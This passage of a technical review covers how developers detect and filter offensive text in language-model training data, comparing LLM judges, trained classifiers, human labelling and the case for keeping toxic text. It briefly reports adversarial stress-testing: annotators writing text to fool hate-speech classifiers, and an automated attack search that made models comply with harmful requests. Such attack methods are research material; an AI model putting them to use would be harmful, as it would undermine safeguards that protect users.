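The researchers called this self-diagnosis because they wanted models to recognise their own toxic text. They tested six attributes, including profanity and attacks on identity, with 20,000 generated sentences for each. The smallest model, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance. Average accuracy was 72.7% for GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 87.3% for T5 with 11 billion.

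These figures measure agreement with Perspective API, not with people. The researchers also selected the sentences Perspective had scored highest and lowest for each attribute, which made the task easier than sorting ordinary web pages. Still, the models had received no training or examples for the task.

In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) chose pretraining data by asking a language model whether each C4 document was informative enough to train on. They specified in the question that the document must not contain "harmful, racist, sexist" content. They used the model's probability of answering "yes" as the document's score. Models trained on the highest-scoring documents did better than models trained on all of C4, even when the filter rejected 90% of it.

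That result supports asking questions about quality, but it shows little about offensive text, because a single score covers formatting, useful knowledge and racism. A badly formatted recipe might score below a fluent racist essay, and the developer could not tell from the scores which fault had lowered them. A filter for offensive text therefore needs a separate question about offensiveness.

### Judges with detailed instructions

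By 2025 the short question had grown into more detailed instructions. The prompt that Mendu and colleagues used to label Common Crawl included worked examples and asked GPT-4 Omni to reason before answering.

On 491 pages labelled by two experts, this prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Perspective API's precision was only slightly lower, but it missed about half of the toxic pages. The prompt did best on sexual content, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87. On hate and violence, its precision was 0.73 and its recall was 0.61. As with the team's trained classifier, many of the errors were on pages that reported hateful statements. The team had revised the prompt to improve its results on this evaluation set, so it might do worse on new pages.

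In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for a language model to score text. Mild profanity scores 1, and hate speech or a violent threat scores 5. The model gives the highest score that applies and a brief reason, such as "hate speech".

On this scale, the polite sentence about Velmarans should score 3, the level for stereotypes and prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent. The court report's score is less certain, because slurs belong at level 4 and the instructions make no exception for quotations. A model that followed them literally might remove the report, but a developer who noticed the problem could add an exception in one line.

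The written reasons help developers find scoring mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 4 points to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. A small Qwen model gave 3 points to Christmas worksheets for kindergarten children, citing "illegal activity". GPT-4o, the team's reference model, rated both pages safe.

Maini and colleagues chose a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for large-scale labelling, paired it with a small classifier, and kept the higher of the two scores. This catches more unsafe text but also includes false alarms from both models.

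### What each judgement costs

Using a commercial model to judge every page is usually too expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that filters text by school grade, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a large educational web corpus, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. The project instead labelled a sample and trained a classifier on the results.

Smaller specialised models are far cheaper. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, trained models to label 18 properties of a document, including how safe its content is. Their 4-billion-parameter version labels 27 documents a second on one H100 chip, or a million in 10.3 hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, that is about $20 per million documents. Labelling the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers had after deduplication would take about 100,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $200,000.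 A large developer could afford that, and the *propella-1* team has already published labels for more than 3 billion documents.

The specialised models cost little but are less flexible. Larger models labelled the training examples using instructions of about 14,000 tokens. The specialised models learned those instructions from the examples, so they need a prompt of only about 800 tokens. A developer who wants to change the definition of unsafe content probably has to produce new labels and train the model again, because editing the short prompt isn't enough. This largely removes one of the main attractions of written rules, which is that developers can change them without relabelling.

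Training a classifier to copy a judge can also add errors. Mendu and colleagues used their prompt's labels to train HarmFormer, a 149-million-parameter classifier. For hate and violence, HarmFormer found only 44% of the pages that the prompt had labelled toxic, and the prompt had found only 61% of the pages that the experts had labelled toxic. Multiplying the two gives a rough guess of 27% for HarmFormer's recall against the experts' labels. It is rough because the figures come from different test sets and HarmFormer may catch some pages that the prompt misses.

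Idahl and colleagues checked their models against Gemini 3 Pro instead of human readers, and they acknowledge that shared biases could inflate the agreement. Content filters on commercial models also sometimes blocked their requests to label offensive documents, so people had to label a small number by hand.

Calling the judge only for doubtful cases also saves money. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, first runs a cheap toxicity classifier. It accepts texts with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. This works well if the classifier's mistakes fall mostly in the middle. But the judge is most useful for texts like polite contempt, which may score low enough to be accepted without reaching it, and court reports full of slurs, which may score high enough to be rejected the same way.

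### How wording and layout change the result

A written rule works reliably only if the model responds to it consistently. Schick and colleagues found that replacing individual words in their question usually made little difference, but removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" severely reduced accuracy for almost all their models. When they asked about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models did no better than chance.

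Newer models are much more capable, but the definition they are given still affects their answers. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three recent models label 600 online comments using four published definitions of hate speech. Switching definitions changed between 2.9% and 5.0% of the labels, depending on the model. Paraphrasing a definition changed 1.4% to 2.2%.

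Those shares are small, but the comments also contained little hate speech. One model, Gemma 4, labelled 0.3% of the comments as hate speech under one definition and 2.8% under another. In a sample of 600, that is about 2 comments against 17, too few to estimate the ratio precisely. In a corpus of billions of pages, though, a similar difference could determine whether a filter keeps or removes tens of millions of pages.

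More detailed definitions may help. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) finds that models' answers generally vary less as definitions become more informative. The answers diverge again when one definition covers implied hatred and another lists exceptions. This variation is desirable because a model's answers should change when the definition changes in substance.

Changes unrelated to the rule are harder to defend. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) kept the definitions fixed and varied only the layout of the task. They showed models tweets singly or in batches of six, asked about offensive language and hate speech together or separately, and sometimes asked for a confidence score. Across seven models and twelve layouts, the share of the same 3,000 tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

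Much of that range came from the choice of model. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%. Layout also affected the results, in ways that were hard to predict. Presenting tweets in batches raised the share labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four.

Repeating a test would not reveal this problem. Reiter and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa was 0.91 when they repeated the same task with the same model, and 0.76 when they changed the layout. Agreement with the majority of human labellers was only 0.54.

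A prompt tuned for one model may fail on another. When Mendu and colleagues gave their prompt to Gemini 2 Flash, recall fell from 0.79 to 0.55. With Gemma 2, a smaller open model, it fell to 0.23. To repeat the filtering, others therefore need the exact model and the layout of the task as well as the prompt.

A language model's judgments may also depend on features of the text that a reader of the question wouldn't expect to matter. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5 the question that human raters had answered about 1.25 million news comments. Of the comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". A filter built on such judgments would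 probably remove far more harmless forum replies than harmless encyclopedia articles, because people in forums address one another.

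## The case for human review

The words "Proud plonder, third generation" are friendly when a Velmaran writes them on a street-party invitation, but they are a threat when a stranger paints them on a Velmaran family's door. A filter that receives only the words has to treat both cases alike, whether it uses a word list or a language model. Advocates of human review want people to make the judgement because somebody who knows the speaker, the audience and the purpose can tell the two cases apart.

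Existing classifiers make the errors this argument predicts. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, which scores a short text without information about its author or audience. The studies it cites found that Perspective mistakes replies opposing hatred for hatred, flags reclaimed slurs too often and misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge.

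But human reviewers need the context too. A worker who rates isolated sentences has no more information about the speaker than the classifier has, so the argument supports human review best when reviewers see whole pages and know the community that wrote them.

Nobody can read an entire crawl, so people have to judge most pages indirectly, by choosing sources, setting thresholds, labelling examples and checking samples.

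### How BigScience built ROOTS

BigScience relied on human choices more than most projects. The year-long collaboration began in May 2021 and involved more than a thousand people. Its corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and BigScience used it to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the participants assembled the corpus.

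Participants selected the sources for about 62% of the text. BigScience held hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which brings together African researchers to work on African languages. People added sources in their own languages to a shared catalogue and described each one, which produced 252 entries. Participants separately proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range, and the team extracted those sites' pages from 18 releases of Common Crawl.

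Choosing sources this way keeps out a lot of offensive text without any test for offensiveness, because a pornographic site that nobody nominates never enters the training data.

People also checked what the cleaning programs did. One early program deleted any line that appeared on several pages of a site, since such lines are usually menus or advertisements. On one site it also deleted much of the articles' text, because Common Crawl had archived the same articles at several addresses. The team noticed this by comparing pages before and after cleaning. They changed the program to discard duplicate addresses first, and the cleaned text from that site grew from 7 to 134 megabytes.

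The other 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a multilingual corpus extracted from Common Crawl. The team added it partly because the chosen sources left them about a third short of the text they needed. They filtered it by measures such as repetition, page length, perplexity and the share of flagged words. For each of 13 languages, native speakers set the thresholds, using a tool that showed what a given threshold would remove.

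Together these filters removed 5.2% of the Basque documents, 17.2% of the English and 48.8% of the Bengali. Part of this variation may come from the people who set the thresholds, since two careful speakers of the same language could easily choose different ones.

The instructions for the flagged-word lists avoid most of the faults of the C4 word list. Contributors were to keep only words that are associated with pornography and always have a sexual meaning. They were to delete words with medical, scientific or everyday uses, all insults, and all words for race or sexual orientation. The resulting filter removed about 1% of documents in each language.

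Under those instructions, "plonder" could not be on the list. A page of abuse against Velmarans would stay in the corpus unless it failed a test for something else, such as repetition. In the best-documented case of human review, therefore, people decided with some care to filter pornographic spam but not hateful text.

Relying on native speakers also limited the corpus, because the team used OSCAR only for languages in which speakers could supply the settings. ROOTS includes many African languages, but those from African language families contribute only about 0.4 gigabytes. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on fairly large digital sources still favours privileged voices.

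### How labels become a toxicity classifier

Developers without many volunteers usually pay people to label anywhere from a few thousand to a few million examples. They write a definition, show each text to several people, and combine the answers into a single value, such as the share who called the text toxic. They then train a model to predict that value from the text. The model approximates the labellers' judgement and can label billions of pages.

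Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, built Perspective API this way, starting from a collaboration with the foundation behind Wikipedia. Perspective eventually covered 18 languages and had 38 million training records. Jigsaw also released labelled comments for three public competitions, and other developers have used them to train their own classifiers, including Detoxify, the most used open alternative. In 29 of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, researchers used Perspective to filter text for training language models.

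Jigsaw's published definition of toxic text, which is the usual one, requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people away. Its instructions let labellers mark a comment as toxic if *either* part applied, so the classifier learned a broader category than its users were told about. The classifier also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so when used to filter a crawl it would miss abuse further down a long page, as the trigger-phrase filter would.

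The scores are easy to misread as well. Jigsaw normalised them on a set of comments in which half were toxic. Suppose that a score s is exactly the chance that a text is toxic in such a balanced set. In a corpus where only a share p of texts are toxic, the chance falls to

sp / (sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)).

If 2% of pages are toxic, a page that scores 0.9 has only about a 16% chance of being toxic. A developer who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance will delete far more harmless text than they intend.

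Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Results were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that used a later version of the tool to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing models. The later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic.

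A developer can avoid that dependence by training a classifier. The Allen Institute for AI trained two for Dolma, a corpus it released before the one for Olmo 3. One detects hateful text and the other detects "not safe for work" text. It trained both on Jigsaw's labelled comments using fastText, a method fast enough to run on a whole web crawl.

In effect, fastText learns a weight for every word, averages the weights across the text and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose it has learned a weight of +30 for "plonder" and −1 for every other word.

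| Text | Words | Average weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street-party invitation | 8 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| The abuse | 10 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| The sentence from the court report | 14 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| A 100-word court report that uses the slur once | 100 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| The polite contempt | 11 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The friendly invitation gets the highest score and the contempt gets the lowest. Real classifiers do better because they learn a different weight for each word and can learn weights for short phrases. But a model this simple still behaves much like a word list with adjustable penalties, even if thoughtful people labelled its examples. Larger models can take more account of word order and meaning, but they need more computation per page.

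Classifiers are also less reliable on text unlike their training examples. *Toxicity of the Commons* tested an existing classifier on digitised books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The classifier gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and reacted to words such as "army" and "fear".

The team therefore trained its own open classifier, Celadon, with very little human labelling. People rated about 15 passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice, based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The team used these ratings to refine a prompt for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, which then labelled 2 million passages. Celadon learned from about 640,000 of them.

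The scale handles quotation well because it gives a score of 0 to passages that mention a stereotype objectively. But 15 passages are far too few to show how reliable Llama's labels are. Even if the model had agreed with people on all 15, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, because a model with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of labeling all 15 correctly.

### Choosing which examples to label

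Labelling random text wastes most of the labellers' time when the target is rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI trained its moderation classifier. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.017% contained hateful threats, so a labeller would have to read about 5,900 random prompts, on average, to find one.

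OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps to decide what people label next. The classifier scores a large random batch, and the labellers receive a mixture of three kinds of text:

- random samples, which keep part of the training set similar to real traffic
- samples with high scores, which are likely to be offensive
- samples with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier is least sure

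The team then retrains the classifier on the new labels and repeats the process. A label near 0.5 is valuable because the answer is hardest to predict. In information theory, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer with probability s is

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s),

which is 1 bit when s is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when s is 0.01. If the scores are roughly accurate, one label at 0.5 resolves as much uncertainty as a dozen labels at 0.01.

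Labellers found up to 22 times as many offensive examples in rare categories with active learning as with random sampling. If the gain were that large for hateful threats, they would find one in about every 270 prompts instead of one in every 5,900. OpenAI used active learning to build a system for moderating prompts and replies, but a developer could use the same procedure to train a filter for a web crawl.

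Active learning can miss offensive text that the classifier is confident is harmless. If the classifier gives a politely contemptuous passage a score of 0.02, that passage will reach a labeller only through the random samples, and very rarely.

The labels need checking too, and random checks are nearly useless. Hateful threats are so rare that a labeller who marked every prompt as free of them would agree with an auditor more than 99.9% of the time. For each category, OpenAI's auditors instead checked ten samples that labellers had marked as offensive and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5. The team also held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions when labellers and auditors disagreed.

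To find remaining labelling mistakes, the team split its training set in half, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. The team flagged texts where the model and the label disagreed, and auditors checked some of them. If more than 30% of the checked texts were mislabelled, people relabelled all the flagged texts.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used people to find the confident mistakes that active learning misses. They started with a classifier trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets and asked trained annotators to write text that would fool it. They then trained a new classifier using that text and asked the annotators to fool that one. After four rounds they had about 41,000 entries, 54% of them hateful.

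From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label. An annotator might change the target of an insult from "black people" to "the local council", or turn an attack into "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Pairs like these teach the classifier that neither the group's name nor the insult is enough by itself to make a text hateful. In the third and fourth rounds, annotators also took inspiration from real hate sites.

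The researchers tested each round's classifier on HateCheck, a set of short examples designed to expose particular weaknesses. Accuracy rose from 60% in the first round to 95% in the fourth, a large gain from a fairly small amount of text. These results probably overstate how well the classifier would work on a web crawl, because the test examples are short and hateful pages are much rarer in a crawl than in the training set.

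### What it costs to read a corpus

Without word-list filtering, C4 would contain 198 billion tokens. If a token is about a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, one person would need 13.2 million hours to read it once, or about 6,600 working years of 2,000 hours each.

In January 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing company that employed labellers in Kenya, $12.50 per hour to label offensive text. At that rate, reading C4 once would cost about $165 million. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication. If those documents were as long as C4's, getting just one labeller's opinion on each would cost about $4 billion.

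Sama's employees told *TIME* that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the figure at 70. By the employees' numbers, each passage cost 45 to 75 cents, so a million would cost at least $450,000. The small specialised models from *propella-1* label a million documents for about $20.

Checking a sample is far cheaper than reading everything. To estimate a share p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

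n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

random documents. If the developer expects 5% of documents to be offensive and wants to be within one percentage point, n is 1,825. At C4's average length, one person could read them in about 61 hours, for about $760. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so the same sample works for a million pages or ten billion.

Rarer kinds of text require larger samples. If 0.2% of pages contain open hatred, a margin of error of one percentage point is useless, and estimating the share to within 0.05 points requires a sample of about 30,700 documents.

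Recall is especially hard to measure. The filter in the table of 10,000 pages near the start of this reference caught 160 offensive pages and missed 40. A developer can estimate the misses by reading a sample of the pages the filter kept, but only 0.4% of those are offensive, so a sample of 1,825 would contain about eight. With so few, the developer could say only that recall was between about 66% and 90%.

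Reviewers can therefore tell by reading relatively few pages whether a corpus is badly contaminated and whether most of the pages a filter removes are harmless. They have to read many more to find out what the filter misses.

### China's sampling requirements

China has included this kind of sampling in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard, GB/T 45652, is only recommended, but a companion standard with the same status supports the government's registration of AI services, so a developer who wants to offer a chatbot to the public has good reason to comply.

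For text, the standard calls for both keyword libraries and a trained classifier. Developers must filter all their training data, but the filtering clause lists manual checks as only one possible method. The requirement for human sampling is in the section on evaluation:

| Check | Amount | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| People read a random sample | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of listed risks |
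| Keywords, classifiers or similar tools scan a sample | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of listed risks |
| Developers assess each source before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |

If people checked a sample of 4,000 items, a corpus with 3% bad items would almost always pass and one with 5% would almost always fail.

But the limit is loose for hateful text. Mendu and colleagues counted hate and violence on only about 0.2% of raw Common Crawl pages. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese standard uses different categories, which include political content that the government prohibits. But a developer could probably leave in nearly all the open hatred in a typical crawl and use less than half of the 4% allowance.

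The companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), also requires labellers to be trained and pass an assessment, and bars them from both labelling and reviewing in the same task. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

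### Readers disagree

If people can't agree on what is offensive, it is unclear whose judgement a filter should copy. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Vidgen and colleagues reached 0.815 in their second round, which is very high for this subject. In the third round alpha fell to 0.55, which they compare with 0.45 for an earlier set of labelled Wikipedia comments.

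These figures have worse consequences in a crawl than in a balanced dataset. Suppose that readers call a share p of pages offensive and that their agreement is α. If one reader calls a page offensive, the chance that a second reader agrees is

α + (1 − α)p.

With an alpha of 0.55, a second reviewer would also flag 78% of the pages the first had flagged if half of all pages were offensive, but only 56% if 2% were. In the second case, the reviewers would disagree on almost half of the pages the first had flagged.

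Reviewers may also agree least where human judgement seems most necessary. Vidgen and colleagues note that the third round contained more "animosity", their term for implicit or subtle abuse, and that people tend to disagree more about it. Polite contempt belongs in that category. Human review looks better than a word list for such text, but it does not give a single clear answer.

Annotators' demographics and beliefs can affect what they label toxic in contested cases, according to studies cited by Hartmann and colleagues. In one of these studies, from 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate AAE as toxic. Jigsaw did not publish the demographics of Perspective's labellers, so outsiders can't tell how much those demographics affected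 its scores.

Using a small team of annotators creates another problem, because a classifier may learn some of their habits as well as the features of hate speech. This apparently happened in Vidgen and colleagues' second round, which used ten annotators. The classifier did well on new text from people whose work was in its training data, but its performance dropped substantially on text from other annotators.

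Defenders of human review can reply that disagreement is useful information. If nine of ten readers find a page hateful, developers can filter it out with some confidence, but they might keep a page that splits readers evenly. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that scores reflect how much people agree, and that researchers record disagreements between groups instead of averaging them away.

Word lists and prompts don't resolve these disagreements either, and they make the disagreements harder to see. Human labels can show where reviewers disagree, which is arguably an advantage if the developer publishes that information.

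### Whose norms the guidelines carry

Written guidelines reduce disagreement among labellers by moving the judgement to the people who write the guidelines. Vidgen and colleagues told their labellers that attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals were outside their definition of hate. Markov and colleagues based one category of sexual content mainly on what is illegal in the United States. Both choices are defensible, but many people would have chosen differently, and a classifier trained on the labels applies the choice to every page.

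Guidelines can also contain factual mistakes. Jigsaw assumes in its definition that toxic comments drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. This suggests that these posts keep at least some readers engaged.

Norms and training data developed in one language may transfer badly to others. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A developer who used one threshold for both languages would remove the English insult and keep the Hindi one.

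This objection applies to every method, since somebody also has to write the word list or the prompt. Human review at least lets a developer involve more people in the decision. BigScience let native speakers set the thresholds for their own languages. Vidgen and colleagues gave others much more to inspect than Jigsaw's users had, publishing their guidelines and marking each entry with an anonymous annotator number so that readers could look for bias in individual annotators.

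### Harm to the people who label

Labelling offensive text means reading it for hours at a time. *TIME*'s 2023 investigation described Sama employees in Kenya who read accounts of sexual abuse, violence and hatred so that OpenAI could train a classifier. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four employees *TIME* interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

Other workers have taken Sama to court over moderating Facebook, a different job that involves images and video as well as text. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama in May 2022 over its working conditions. Another 43 moderators began a case in March 2023, arguing that Meta was also responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma,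 exploitation claims* (Muthoni) describes a further case, in which 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each.

The disputes continued through 2026. On November 9, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. That may make it harder for workers to collect any damages from the company. Eight days later, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) described moderators in Nairobi who were still pressing Meta over the harm they say the job did to them.

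Better methods can expose fewer people to offensive text, but they may make the work worse for those who still do it. Active learning saves money by giving labellers more offensive text to review. A labeller might see about 40 toxic pages, most of them sexual, in 1,000 random web pages, but hundreds in 1,000 pages chosen for their high scores. In the adversarial method, people study hate sites and write new abuse. Vidgen and colleagues hired only 20 annotators, partly because they had to protect the annotators' welfare.

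A developer can have a language model label the worst material and have people check a small share of the labels, as long as that share is large enough to reveal the model's errors. Shorter shifts, counselling and the right to skip a text would also help reviewers. Better pay is affordable, at least for sampling, because doubling Sama's rate of $12.50 an hour would add about $760 to the cost of checking 1,825 pages.

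## The case for keeping offensive text

Every method described so far deletes text. Some researchers think this is a mistake even when the text is correctly identified as offensive, because a model that has read very little abuse may be bad at recognising it, as a study of 28 models (described later) found. A language model has to recognise abuse to respond to it sensibly as a chatbot or to help moderate a forum.

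A developer who accepts this argument can leave offensive text in the pretraining corpus and correct the model in post-training, or can keep most of the content but label, mask or rewrite the offensive parts to change what the model learns from it.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail for keeping offensive text in training data. A language model turns a passage into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space those numbers describe. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

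A concept is hard to suppress without side effects when its direction in the model overlaps with those of other concepts. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the direction for informal speech, pushing the model away from toxicity will also make its prose more formal. Li and colleagues suspected that the overlap is worst for concepts that rarely appear in the training data, and filtering makes toxicity one of those concepts.

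They measured the overlap of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to every other one, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the highest value among them can't be lower than

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

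Researchers trained a toy model with 4 dimensions on sequences that contained 12 patterns, for which the minimum possible overlap is 0.43. The common patterns had an average overlap of about 0.8. The rare patterns overlapped more, but as the researchers added examples of them, their overlap fell sharply towards that of the common patterns.

That supports the mechanism, though only in a model thousands of times simpler than any that people use.

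### Adding 4chan to C4

For a more realistic test, the team trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, and the toxic text came from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and obscene posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

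More 4chan text made the models steadily better at detecting toxicity but barely changed their general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% 4chan text and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so all three models did only slightly better than chance.

The team used probes to test whether the concept of toxicity had become more distinct inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic text from harmless text using only a model's internal numbers. The team trained one on each of the 384 attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). But the 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, and the team's method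 of correcting the model relies on those heads.

The team also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the 25% model. The 25% model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also the identity terms "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's list includes "Gay". Pushing a model away from such a direction might make it less likely to mention these groups at all, which would show up as an improvement in its toxicity score.

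### What steering achieved

The main correction Li and colleagues tested was steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 most informative heads away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. They tried three strengths and had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which contains statements about 13 groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains openings that tend to provoke toxic text. Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The last column shows the model's loss on ordinary web text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, so a rise of 0.05 means about 5% more perplexity.

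| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

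Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it scored lower on ToxiGen than the clean model did with strong steering, and it lost almost no quality.

The advantage is less clear at higher steering strengths. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have nearly the same loss, so comparing them is fair. The 4chan model does far better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The very low scores in the last row come with an 84% rise in perplexity, which few developers would accept.

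Above 10% 4chan text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean model. The team chose 10% for its comparisons because it worked best in this setup, and advises developers to find their own figure by experiment.

Most developers correct their models by further training, so the team's results for other methods may matter more than its steering results. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, benefited little from the 4chan text. The ToxiGen score was 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the 10% model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, benefited much more. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the 10% model, and the RealToxicityPrompts score was 29.67 and 13.02, with almost no change in loss. This is arguably the paper's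 most persuasive result, because DPO is a standard form of preference training.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. The team used an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. A gap of that size could easily be chance, and steering had also damaged the 4chan model more.

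### How far one small model and one forum can carry the argument

The experiment added toxic text to a filtered corpus, whereas a developer normally decides whether to remove the few percent of offensive pages already in a crawl. The 5% version is closest to that choice. After DPO it scored 33.91 on ToxiGen and 19.85 on RealToxicityPrompts, so it had already gained a good part of the benefit. The baseline also contained some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues counted 2.1% of C4's pages as toxic.

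A bigger difficulty is that posts on one 4chan board resemble one another. They share slang, length and subject matter, so a model could learn a direction for "sounds like 4chan" that is easy to find and suppress. The offensive text in a crawl is more varied. It includes pornography, news comments, old novels and polite essays about who is suited to positions of trust, which may not share a direction that is as easy to find and suppress.

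Model size could also matter. Larger models have more dimensions, and their corpora are so large that even a strict filter leaves plenty of offensive examples. If 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is offensive, it contains 10 billion offensive tokens, several times the roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text used to train the 10% model. Large filtered models may therefore already have the benefit if it depends on the number of offensive examples rather than their share of the corpus. The experiment can't separate these effects because the number and share rose together.

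It is hard to tell how much offensive text large developers filter out. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, cite Meta's Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma as examples of pretraining on unfiltered or lightly filtered text and suppressing the resulting behavior later. But they also say that Meta and Google removed toxic or sexual text from the data for Llama 3 and Gemma, using criteria the companies have not fully disclosed, so it is unclear how light the filtering was. These examples show that large companies rely heavily on post-training, but not that they agree with Li and colleagues about the value of toxic text.

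### Base models and later training

People who use a base model, which has had no post-training, get the extra toxicity without the correction. In the table, the uncorrected 4chan model scores about eight points higher than the clean one on ToxiGen and 15 points higher on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues reply that fewer and fewer people use base models directly. That is a fair answer for a company that offers only a finished chatbot, but a poor one for a developer that publishes its base model, because other developers will build on it and may not know that it needs correcting.

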